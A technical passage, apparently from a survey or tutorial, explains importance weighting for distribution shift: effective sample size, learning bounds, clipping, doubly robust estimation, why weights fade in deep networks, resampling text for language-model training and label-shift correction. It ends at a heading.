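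The paper, which is purely theoretical, also covers a regression that uses these weights. If all moments are finite, the regression comes close to the best possible rate, provided the number of unlabelled examples grows at least as fast as the number of labelled ones raised to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would need about 32,000 unlabelled ones from each distribution if ι = 1, and a million if ι = ½.

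### How accurate the weights must be

Let f(x) be the quantity to average over the target, w the true weight and ŵ its estimate. The bias of the reweighted average is then the source average of (ŵ − w)f. In the patient study, a weight of 2.25 instead of 2.5 for older patients lowers the estimated disease rate by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.03. For any f between −1 and 1, the absolute bias is at most the mean absolute error of the weights over the source.

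Adil and Błasiok showed in February 2025 that even dividing two estimated densities can be accurate enough. They measure the error of a density estimate by the integral of its absolute difference from the true density. Suppose this error is at most ε for the target and ε/B for the source, and the true ratio exceeds B/4 with probability at most ε in the target. If all estimated ratios above B are set to zero, on the order of B²/ε² labelled examples are enough to estimate the average of any such f to within a constant times ε.

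The source density has to be B times as accurate as the target density because dividing by it can magnify its errors by up to a factor of B. For ε = 0.05 and B = 20, the allowed errors are 0.05 for the target and 0.0025 for the source, and B²/ε² is 160,000. Adil and Błasiok also prove a lower bound of order B/ε, here 400, for cases where the ratio exceeds B with probability 2ε under the target distribution. This bound holds even if both densities are known exactly. The two figures are far apart, so better methods or proofs may be possible.

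They also give guarantees for logistic regression when source and target belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal or gamma distributions. A low classification loss implies that the estimated ratio is the ratio of two densities close to the true ones, although the method never computes those densities. The number of examples in this guarantee grows as ε⁻⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies that number by 256.

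That figure probably reflects the proof more than logistic regression itself. For normal distributions with known covariance, a sharper analysis shows that the number of examples needed grows as about ε⁻², so halving the error takes four times as many. Estimating the two means separately and dividing the resulting densities takes about the same number of examples, so the case against dividing densities is strongest when their form is unknown.

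## Large weights, missing overlap and high dimension

Exactly correct weights remove the bias of a weighted average, but its variance can be much larger than that of a plain average because a few heavily weighted examples may largely determine the result.

### Effective sample size

Suppose n outcomes are independent and have the same variance σ². With weights wᵢ, the average Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while a plain average of N outcomes has variance σ²/N. The two are equal if

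N = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

This N is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted sample is equivalent to. Equal weights give N = n, and N approaches 1 if a single example has almost all the weight. In a large sample, Σ wᵢ is close to n because the weights average 1 over the source, and Σ wᵢ² is close to n E[w²], where E is the source average, so N is close to n/E[w²].

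In the patient study, E[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625, so the effective sample size is 0.64n, or 320 for the 500 enrolled patients. This figure is only a guide if noise varies with x.

For normal distributions with standard deviations σ_p and σ_q and means that differ by δ,

E[w²] = σ_p² / (σ_q √(2σ_p² − σ_q²)) · exp(δ² / (2σ_p² − σ_q²)).

In Shimodaira's polynomial example, σ_p = 0.5, σ_q = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, so the mean squared weight is 2.39 and 100 training examples have an effective sample size of about 42.

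If both standard deviations are 1, the formula reduces to exp(δ²). With several independent inputs, the density ratio is a product of one ratio per input, so the values of E[w²] multiply too. If the means differ by 0.5 in each of d inputs, E[w²] is exp(0.25d).

| Inputs | E[w²] | Effective size of a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779,000 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82,000 |
| 20 | 148 | 6,700 |
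| 40 | 22,000 | 45 |

An analyst who checked the 40 inputs one at a time would see only moderate shifts. The N computed from the sample would typically be several hundred instead of 45, because the examples that contribute most to E[w²] are so rare that a million draws usually include none of them.

### When the variance is infinite

The formula for normal distributions holds only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. Otherwise, E[w²] is infinite, even if the means are equal. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives an example in which the source has standard deviation 1 and the target has standard deviation 10. The largest weight in a sample of n grows roughly as n^0.99, almost as fast as the sample itself, so more data barely reduces its influence. Among 10,000 source examples, the most extreme one typically lies about 4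 source standard deviations from the mean and has a weight of about 250, which is about 2,000 times the median weight. About 69% of the target distribution lies further out, where the sample has no examples.

They also trained classifiers on mixtures of two normal distributions in the plane. When the source components had 0.75 times the spread of the target components, which is just enough for a finite E[w²], weighted training converged fairly quickly. When they had 0.3 times the spread, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

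Unbounded weights can be harmless. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. The ratio of their densities has no upper limit, but it is huge only where both densities are negligible. E[w²] is 1.0025, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter of a percent.

### A learning bound that depends on E[w²]

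The effective sample size describes the average for one fixed predictor. Training compares many predictors, and the one with the lowest weighted loss may owe its rank to luck. Cortes and colleagues bound this effect for losses between 0 and 1 and known weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class satisfies

R(h; q) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) √E[w²] · [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

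Here R̂_w(h) is the weighted average loss on the n training examples, e is the base of natural logarithms, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The *pseudo-dimension* k measures how rich the class of losses is. For linear classifiers judged by their error rate, k is the number of input features plus one.

With 10 inputs, δ = 0.05 and the patient study's E[w²], the second term is 0.52 for 10,000 examples and 0.11 for a million. The bound is too loose to certify a particular classifier, but it shows that learning is possible whenever E[w²] is finite. The exponent 3/8 comes partly from a simplification in the proof, and Cortes and colleagues note that a less readable version of the bound converges faster.

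If the weights are bounded, the main error term is proportional to √(E[w²]/n), or one over the square root of the effective sample size. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this case, which shows that the error does depend on E[w²]. If the class contains a predictor that is always wrong, then under mild conditions some predictor's weighted loss differs from its target risk by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/4n), with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

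### Overlap and the number of covariates

An input that never occurs in the source has no finite weight, and no other example can replace it without an assumption about how outcomes vary with x. As Adil and Błasiok point out, knowing both densities exactly does not help if the source and target share no inputs.

Recording every variable that affects selection, as Zadrozny advises, makes covariate shift more believable but overlap harder to achieve. Adding a covariate never reduces E[w²], because a weight based on fewer covariates is an average of the weights based on all of them, and averaging cannot raise the mean square.

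*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour et al., 2021) examines this conflict in comparisons between treated and untreated people. It shows that if overlap holds with a fixed margin, the average difference between the two groups' covariate means must shrink towards zero as covariates are added, unless the covariates are strongly correlated.

A short calculation gives a similar limit for importance weights. For any score f(x),

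E_q[f] − E_p[f] = E_p[(w − 1)(f − E_p[f])] ≤ √(E[w²] − 1) · SD_p(f),

where SD_p is the standard deviation in the source. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated in the source and have variance 1. Taking f to be the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its difference in means, shows that the squared differences add up to at most E[w²] − 1. To keep a fifth of the sample, E[w²] must be at most 5, so the squared differences can add up to at most 4. The root-mean-square difference can then be 0.63 with 10 inputs, but only 0.2 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000.

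### Ben-David's objection

In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Ben-David calls covariate shift "practically vacuous" without a restriction on how labels depend on x. If no input occurs in both samples, covariate shift permits every training label to be 1 and every target label to be 0. His comment applies to weighting as much as to flexible models.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example without overlap, using a fine grid of points. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Every interval has almost the same probability under both distributions, and the covariate shift assumption holds because no point belongs to both. A classifier trained on the source is still wrong on the entire target.

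Giving the even points a tiny probability in the source restores overlap formally. If that probability is 0.001 in total, those points have a weight of 1,000, but a sample of 500 still has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

A second construction shows that weighting can help or hurt with the same source data and target inputs. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. Every available classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source. With weights, only the examples above 0.9 count, so the threshold moves to 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

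As described, the second case violates covariate shift, but it satisfies the assumption if the source and target inputs above 0.9 are placed on alternating grid points. No algorithm can use labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs to tell the two cases apart. Any algorithm's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it does no better than chance in at least one of them.

Ben-David and colleagues use such constructions to prove that covariate shift is not enough even when combined with either similar input distributions or a single predictor in the class that does well on both source and target. The latter two conditions together are sufficient without covariate shift.

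These are worst cases, since labels rarely alternate between neighbouring points in real problems, and a smoothness assumption rules such examples out. But smoothness helps less as the number of input variables grows. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) bounds the error of giving each target point the label of its nearest source example. One term of the bound is proportional to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of source examples and d is the number of input variables. With 10 variables, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples.

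Moderate weights don't remove the difficulty either. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), consider problems with a finite number |X| of possible inputs. Covariate shift holds, no weight exceeds 2, and the learner knows a very simple class that contains a perfect predictor for the target. Even so, there are such classes for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

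√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

With 40 yes-or-no inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 810,000 examples.

This is consistent with the bound of Cortes and colleagues, which assumes that the weights are known. Here E[w²] is at most 2, so the problem would be easy if the weights were known. So many examples are needed because the learner must find out which inputs are more likely under the target distribution when nothing links one input to another. Most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect.

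Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), replace the worst case with an average over a prior distribution of problems. They measure difficulty by how much uncertainty about the target labels remains after the learner sees both samples, and they prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's risk.

### Clipping and normalising

The simplest remedy for large weights is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a cap θ with θ. For the example with 40 inputs, the table shows how much of the total weight remains after clipping and the resulting effective sample size of a million examples.

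| Cap | Weight kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 3,300 |
| 100 | 57% | 14,000 |
| 10 | 30% | 53,000 |

Capping the weights reduces the influence of inputs that are much more common in the target than in the source. With a cap of 100, the weighted loss can understate the target risk by up to 0.43 if losses lie between 0 and 1.

In Cortes and colleagues' experiment with the wider source, clipping had no visible effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect clipping to help more when large weights are estimation errors than when they are correct. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight. The number of groups controls the strength of the weighting, from none with a single group to full with one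 example per group. When they chose this number by cross-validation, the classifier converged faster than with full weights.

*Self-normalising* divides the weighted sum by Σ wᵢ instead of n. This common factor does not affect the choice of predictor, but it does change the estimated risk. In repeated samples of 500 from the study's source, the number of older patients and the share of ill patients in each age group vary by chance, so the estimated disease rate varies too. Its standard deviation is 0.036 with division by n and 0.029 with division by Σ wᵢ. Self-normalising also introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

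Normalising can also hide missing overlap. When the study enrols no older patients, the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a sign of the problem. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this sign and changes the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, the rate for younger patients. If the source and target distributions are far apart, normalising leaves one example with nearly all the weight.

### Doubly robust estimators

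As in the earlier patient example, a doubly robust estimate is a model's average prediction over the target plus a weighted correction. Let f(x) be the true average outcome at x, f̂ the model and ŵ the estimated weight. In large samples, the estimate approaches

E_q[f̂] + E_p[ŵ (y − f̂)].

The true average is E_q[f]. By the reweighting identity, E_q[f̂ − f] = E_p[w(f̂ − f)], and y can be replaced by f because it averages f at each x. The error is therefore

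E_p[w(f̂ − f)] + E_p[ŵ(f − f̂)] = E_p[(ŵ − w)(f − f̂)].

This product is zero if either the weights or the model is right. If both are slightly wrong, it is usually much smaller than either error alone. Suppose the weight for older patients is 2.25 instead of 2.5 and the model gives them a disease rate of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Weighting alone gives 0.37 and the model alone gives 0.35. Combining them gives 0.395, close to the true 0.40.

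Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, use this idea to train a regression g, which may be simpler than f̂. They choose the g that minimises

source average of ŵ [(y − g)² − (f̂ − g)²] + target average of (f̂ − g)².

If ŵ is right, the two (f̂ − g)² terms cancel on average and leave the usual weighted loss. If f̂ is right, g appears in the expanded bracket only in the term −2g(y − f̂), which averages to zero at every x, so the weights don't affect the choice of g.

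Kato and colleagues estimate ŵ and f̂ on one half of the data, evaluate the loss on the other half, and then swap the halves. Errors in an estimated density ratio often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The method multiplies these errors by the errors of f̂, so the parameters of g can still converge at the rate 1/√n.

However, the correction still multiplies noisy outcomes by the weights. If the noise has variance σ² everywhere, the correction adds σ² E[w²]/n to the variance, even if f̂ and ŵ are exact. With 40 inputs and a million labels, this is again the variance from averaging the noise in only 45 examples. Kato and colleagues exclude the extreme cases by assuming a bounded density ratio.

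### Minimax classification

In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) argue that reweighting has large estimation errors when the bias is strong and labelled data are limited. Their classifier instead minimises the worst-case loss on the target over all label distributions that match certain statistics of the source data.

The solution resembles logistic regression, except that it multiplies the score for each class by p(x)/q(x), the reciprocal of the importance weight. A log-odds score of 5 means a probability of 99.3% where the weight is 1, but only 51% where the weight is 100. The classifier's predictions are therefore less confident where the source has little data. The drawback is that its predictions are uncertain for many target inputs, including those where the pattern in the source would have held.

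### The Wasserstein estimator

*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (January 2026) uses nearest-neighbour weights, which minimise the *Wasserstein distance* between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The method needs neither a density ratio nor an outcome model.

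The paper first derives a lower limit on the variance of all estimators that meet standard regularity conditions. With n labelled source examples and m target inputs, the limit is

Var_q(f)/m + E_p[w² Var(y|x)]/n.

With constant noise, the second term is σ² divided by the effective sample size, as for the doubly robust estimator. The paper states that the nearest-neighbour estimator's variance can fall below this limit, to Var_q(y)/m in large samples, when m grows at most in proportion to n.

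That result cannot be right in general. Suppose y does not depend on x and m is twice n. The estimator is then a weighted average of n independent outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs and add up to 1. Its variance is therefore at least σ²/n, but the stated formula gives half that. The formula leaves out the noise shared by target inputs that are assigned the same outcome. The paper's simulation was a weak test of this because noise accounted for only a small part of the variation in outcomes.

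The theorem also requires the average squared distance to the nearest source example to shrink faster than 1/n. The paper verifies the theorem's conditions for inputs distributed uniformly over an interval, but with d input variables that squared distance typically shrinks as n^(−2/d), which is fast enough only for d = 1. The estimator is simple and can work well with few input variables and little noise, but large weights and high dimension still reduce its accuracy.

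## Weighting in deep networks

It is disputed whether weights improve flexible models enough to justify the variance they add. In a large neural network, they may have no lasting effect. Weights change a model by making errors on some examples count more in the loss than errors on others. A network that can fit every training example has no errors to trade off, and many settings of its parameters bring the loss close to zero under any positive weights. The setting that training reaches then depends on the optimisation method.

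### Separable data

A linear classifier computes a score θ·x and predicts the label 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The *margin* of an example is its true label y times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is close to e^(−margin) for large margins. The training data are *separable* if some θ classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite θ minimises the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, therefore makes θ grow without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of θ.

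*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a θ of given length. As θ grows, e^(−margin) shrinks much faster for examples far from the boundary than for the closest ones, so the closest ones eventually determine the direction.

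Positive weights do not change this limit. An example with weight w and margin m contributes

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

to the loss. A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. That amount is fixed, while the margins keep growing. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give an even shorter argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

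Suppose a training set has two examples, a positive one at x = 1 with weight 256 and a negative one at x = −1 with weight 1. The score is ax + b, so the margins are a + b and a − b, and the boundary is at x = −b/a. If the loss is e^(−margin) and training starts at a = b = 0 with very small steps, the margins after training time t (the number of steps times their size) are log(1 + 512t) and log(1 + 2t).

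| Training time | Boundary with weight 256 | Boundary without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 | 0 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary far towards the negative example. The effect then fades very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues find the same rate for almost all separable data sets.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the limit is the same for any weights between two positive constants. They also show that the weights affect how quickly a linear classifier converges to it. Their bound on the distance from the limit is smaller when the examples nearest the decision boundary have the largest weights. If the data are not separable, the weights change the limit itself, because the classifier must trade some errors against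 others.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 relative weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained the network nine times with each, from different random starting points. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

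Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that share. Test accuracy without regularisation was between 80% and 85%. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of runs that had the same weights but different starting points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure uses the majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, and voting removes much of the random variation.

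A picture of a cat almost fully determines its true label, so the weights may have had nothing to correct here. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The network could still fit all the training labels, and the weights still had little effect on its final predictions.

Some common training choices did preserve an effect:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of it. This fits the theory, since the penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit.
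- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. It does not penalise large parameters.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some effect in a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections. The effect disappeared when they removed the normalisation, but they could not identify the mechanism.

The drawback of L2 regularisation is that the strength of the correction depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and the reweighting identity does not determine how large the penalty should be. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that L2 regularisation, but not dropout, restored some of the effect of weighting, and only when the training classes were balanced.

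The fading matters less when training is short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, but practitioners usually fine-tune for only three or four. Weights can therefore still have a large effect in an ordinary training run. When Byrd and Lipton used weights to correct for label shift among all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the benefit appeared early and then faded.

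### Proofs for networks

The proof by Soudry and colleagues covers linear classifiers. Xu, Ye and Ruan study networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, such as those made of rectified linear units without bias terms. They add a penalty on parameter size and let it shrink to zero. If the network can separate the data, its smallest margin, adjusted for parameter size, approaches the largest possible value whatever the importance weights are. The result assumes that training gets close to the lowest penalised loss, which gradient descent on a network may not do. It is also weaker than the linear result, because two networks with the same smallest margin can classify new inputs differently.

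*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies a broader family of methods, in which the weights may change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) One example is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss.

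Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent changes θ by

−η Σ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size and qᵢ is the current weight of example i. This is always a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, there is exactly one combination that, added to the starting value of θ, fits every label. Any method in the family that reaches zero training error must therefore end there. The weights affect only the path. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a model of 784 parameters. Unweighted training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same θ.

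The result extends to fully connected networks trained with squared loss, provided that each training example's weight converges to a positive value. As the layers become wider, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions at any new input shrinks to zero. Weak L2 regularisation changes little. If the regularised network's training error is below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unregularised, unweighted network by at most order √ε. The weights can therefore matter much only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data closely.

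The proof works because a very wide network with squared loss stays close to a linear model throughout training. With the logistic loss and no penalty, the parameters grow without limit and this approximation fails, so Zhai and colleagues have no equivalent theorem for that case and need L2 regularisation to cover classification by wide networks. Practical networks are narrower, and people often stop training early, which the theory excludes. Byrd and Lipton's experiments are therefore more direct evidence about practical classifiers, though they cover only a few data sets.

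### Losses that preserve the effect

Wang and colleagues blame the logistic loss for the fading. Because its tail is exponential, a weight only shifts the margin by a constant. They replace the tail with a power of the margin, such as 1/margin, and leave the loss for small or negative margins much as it was. For a linear classifier and separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises

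Σ wᵢ / (margin of example i)^α,

where α is the power. The weights now affect the limit. In the example with two points and α = 1, the ratio of the two margins approaches the cube root of 256, about 6.3, and the boundary stays near −0.73 however long training lasts.

The cube root also explains why their theorem requires weights larger than the importance weights. The theorem covers two classes that form clusters in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. The common class has τ times as many training examples as the rare one, while the classes are equally common in the target. The importance weight of a rare example relative to a common one is therefore τ, but the theorem requires about τ³. With an imbalance of 10 to 1, that means a relative weight of 1,000 instead of 10. Under further conditions, the error of the classifier trained with these weights goes to zero as the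 sample and the dimension grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe. The larger weights work because of where gradient descent ends up, and the reweighting identity does not justify them.

The theorems cover only linear classifiers, so Wang and colleagues tested networks on two image tasks. One was to tell cats from dogs again, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data and equal numbers in the test data. The other was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Its training set had 1,446 examples of the most common combination of hair colour and sex and 33 of the least common, while its test set had equal numbers of all four combinations. "Raised weights" are the importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the celebrities. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs.

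| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial tail | Celebrities, cross-entropy | Celebrities, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Raised weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Importance weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and equals the logistic loss when there are two classes. Weights clearly helped when the loss had a polynomial tail. But on the animal dataset, the polynomial-tailed loss with ordinary importance weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy, and it needed raised weights to do better. Early stopping with cross-entropy did about as well on the animal dataset and better on the celebrity dataset, so changing the loss is most useful when there is a reason to train to a perfect fit.

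Another option is to discard examples from the larger groups. Unlike weighting, this changes which points the network has to fit, and it had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, its accuracy was only 58.5% on the animals. On the celebrities, it reached 82.3% overall and 72.1% for the worst group, compared with 53.3% for the worst group with a tuned polynomial loss. The 72.1% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

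Zhai and colleagues prove that weights also lose their effect under squared loss, which has no exponential tail, so such a tail cannot be the whole explanation. Under squared loss, fitting the training data perfectly removes the weights' influence. Wang and colleagues' remedy is specific to classification, where margins can keep growing after every prediction is correct.

### Weights for images

So far the weights have been known class or group weights. Correcting for covariate shift between two collections of images requires estimating a density ratio, which is hard over thousands of pixel values. Practitioners usually estimate it on *features*, the much shorter list of numbers that a network computes in one of its later layers.

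Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, point out that estimating weights from a network's learned features is circular. Good weights require good features, but a network trained without weights learns features suited to the source. For each small batch of training data, their *dynamic* method estimates weights by kernel mean matching, using either the features or the loss of each example, and then updates the network with the weighted loss. The method needs a small labelled sample from the target because it allows the relation between x and y to change.

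Most of the tests involved wrong training labels. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, kernel mean matching on the raw images reached 44.3% accuracy. Weights computed once from the losses of a pretrained network gave 76.4%, and the dynamic version gave 80.4%. Wrong labels tend to produce large losses, so matching the losses to those of 1,000 correctly labelled examples reduces the weight of the mislabelled ones.

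The gains under label shift were much smaller. On pictures of clothing, with some classes 100 times as common as others in the training data, accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 84.0% with the dynamic method and 83.3% with the true weights. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2 points. At a ratio of 200, accuracy was 79.1%, 81.4% and 80.2%, respectively. The dynamic method is also slow because it solves a matching problem in every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, from May 2026, reports similar or better accuracy with much less computation.

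### What the features must keep

Fang and colleagues prove that features preserve the density ratio if the original example x can be reconstructed from them. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* requires only the weaker condition that the features z be *sufficient*, meaning that once z is known, the rest of x provides no further information about the label y. The method learns z from labelled source data, trains a classifier to distinguish source from target examples using z, and fits a predictor with the resulting weights.

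Discarding irrelevant detail makes the ratio easier to estimate. If the relevant functions have smoothness 2, halving the paper's error bound takes 4,096 times as many examples with 20 inputs, but only 16 times as many with four sufficient features. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six synthetic and real data sets.

If the features z discard information that matters for y, weights that are exactly right for z can still give a wrong estimate. Weighting by q(z)/p(z) corrects the distribution of z but keeps the source's distribution of y given z. In the patient study, covariate shift holds given age. Suppose the features omit age and the remaining information has the same distribution in source and target. The distribution of y given z then differs between source and target, but every patient gets a weight of 1, so the estimated disease rate stays at 0.28 instead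 of 0.40.

A network that learns its features from source labels alone may never learn to represent a detail that matters mainly for inputs that are rare in the source, because that detail has little effect on the training loss. The importance weights cannot reveal the omission, since they are computed from the same features.

### Resampling text for language models

An early large-scale method for text uses the weights to choose training documents. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) start with a huge raw collection and a smaller target corpus, such as Wikipedia and books. They use a fixed rule to sort each document's words and pairs of adjacent words into 10,000 groups, then count how many fall in each group. A document's weight is its probability under the target's group frequencies divided by its probability under the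 raw collection's. They then draw documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The weight can become extreme because it is a product with one factor for every word and pair. A document of 100 words has 199 factors, so if each group is 5% more common in the target, the weight is about 16,000. The model exaggerates such differences because it treats overlapping words and pairs as independent evidence. Drawing without replacement prevents a document from being selected more than once, but the selection then does not match the target exactly.

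Xie and colleagues selected text from The Pile, a public collection that they divided into 1.6 billion passages. In one experiment, they continued training an existing language model, RoBERTa, on text chosen for each of eight specialised tasks. In another, they trained a model from scratch on text resembling Wikipedia and books and tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

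| Method of selection | Specialised tasks | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.20 | |
| Random | 82.58 | 80.25 |
| Classifier with a noisy threshold, as for GPT-3 | 82.88 | 79.85 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.65 | 81.47 |
| Expert choice of sources | 83.46 | |
| Importance resampling | 83.76 | 82.30 |

Resampling did about as well as expert selection on the specialised tasks, and on some of them the differences between the best methods were small compared with the variation between runs. Its advantage on GLUE was clearer. It also needed little compute, taking 4.5 hours to select 100 million documents on one machine with 96 processor cores. The choice of target mattered more than the choice among the better methods. Using text selected for the least suitable of the eight tasks lowered scores by 6% on average.

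Resampling changes the data the model sees by leaving documents out, so its effect need not fade as the effect of loss weights can. The GLUE model also made only four passes over its selected text. But resampling has a weaker guarantee than importance weighting has under covariate shift, because Wikipedia and books stand in for good text in general and are not a sample of the tasks people will use the model for. Matching their word frequencies does not ensure a low loss on those tasks.

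Word counts also miss much of a text's meaning. *DsDm* (2024) groups this method with the GPT-3 classifier as selection by textual similarity, and instead chooses data by modeling how training examples affect the trained network. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) keeps the resampling step but computes the weights from sentence embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that a neural network produces to represent meaning. Xie and colleagues had also tried neural features, which beat random selection on GLUE by 1 to 1.5 points but did no better than word counts and took far more computation.

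## Label shift

Under label shift, the importance weight is q(y)/p(y), one number per class. A problem with ten classes therefore has only ten weights to estimate, even if the inputs are large images.

The label shift assumption is most plausible when y causes x and only the frequency of each y changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but does not change what it looks like on an X-ray. Assuming covariate shift would be wrong here because it implies that a patient with a given cough or X-ray is no more likely to have pneumonia during the outbreak than before.

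Overlap under label shift means that every class in the target also occurs in the source. The label shift assumption can also fail subtly because, as Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, symptoms may depend on a patient's city and living conditions as well as on the disease. If the data record city and living conditions, the assumption only has to hold among patients who share them.

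### Correcting a classifier's probabilities

Once we know the target's class shares, we can correct a classifier without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each class probability by that class's weight and rescale the results to add up to 1:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. In the class-balanced sample of 400 ill and 400 healthy patients, the disease rate among younger patients was 0.27 instead of 0.20. The weights were 0.8 for the ill and 1.2 for the healthy, so the corrected rate is 0.218 / (0.218 + 0.873) = 0.20.

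With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the weights. If the ill have a weight of 0.4 and the healthy 1.6, the odds of illness fall to a quarter. A predicted probability of 0.8 becomes 0.5, so a doctor who treats anyone more likely ill than healthy should treat only patients whose original prediction is above 0.8. Weights in the loss can lose their effect in a large network, but this correction avoids that problem because it is applied after training.

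### Inverting the confusion matrix

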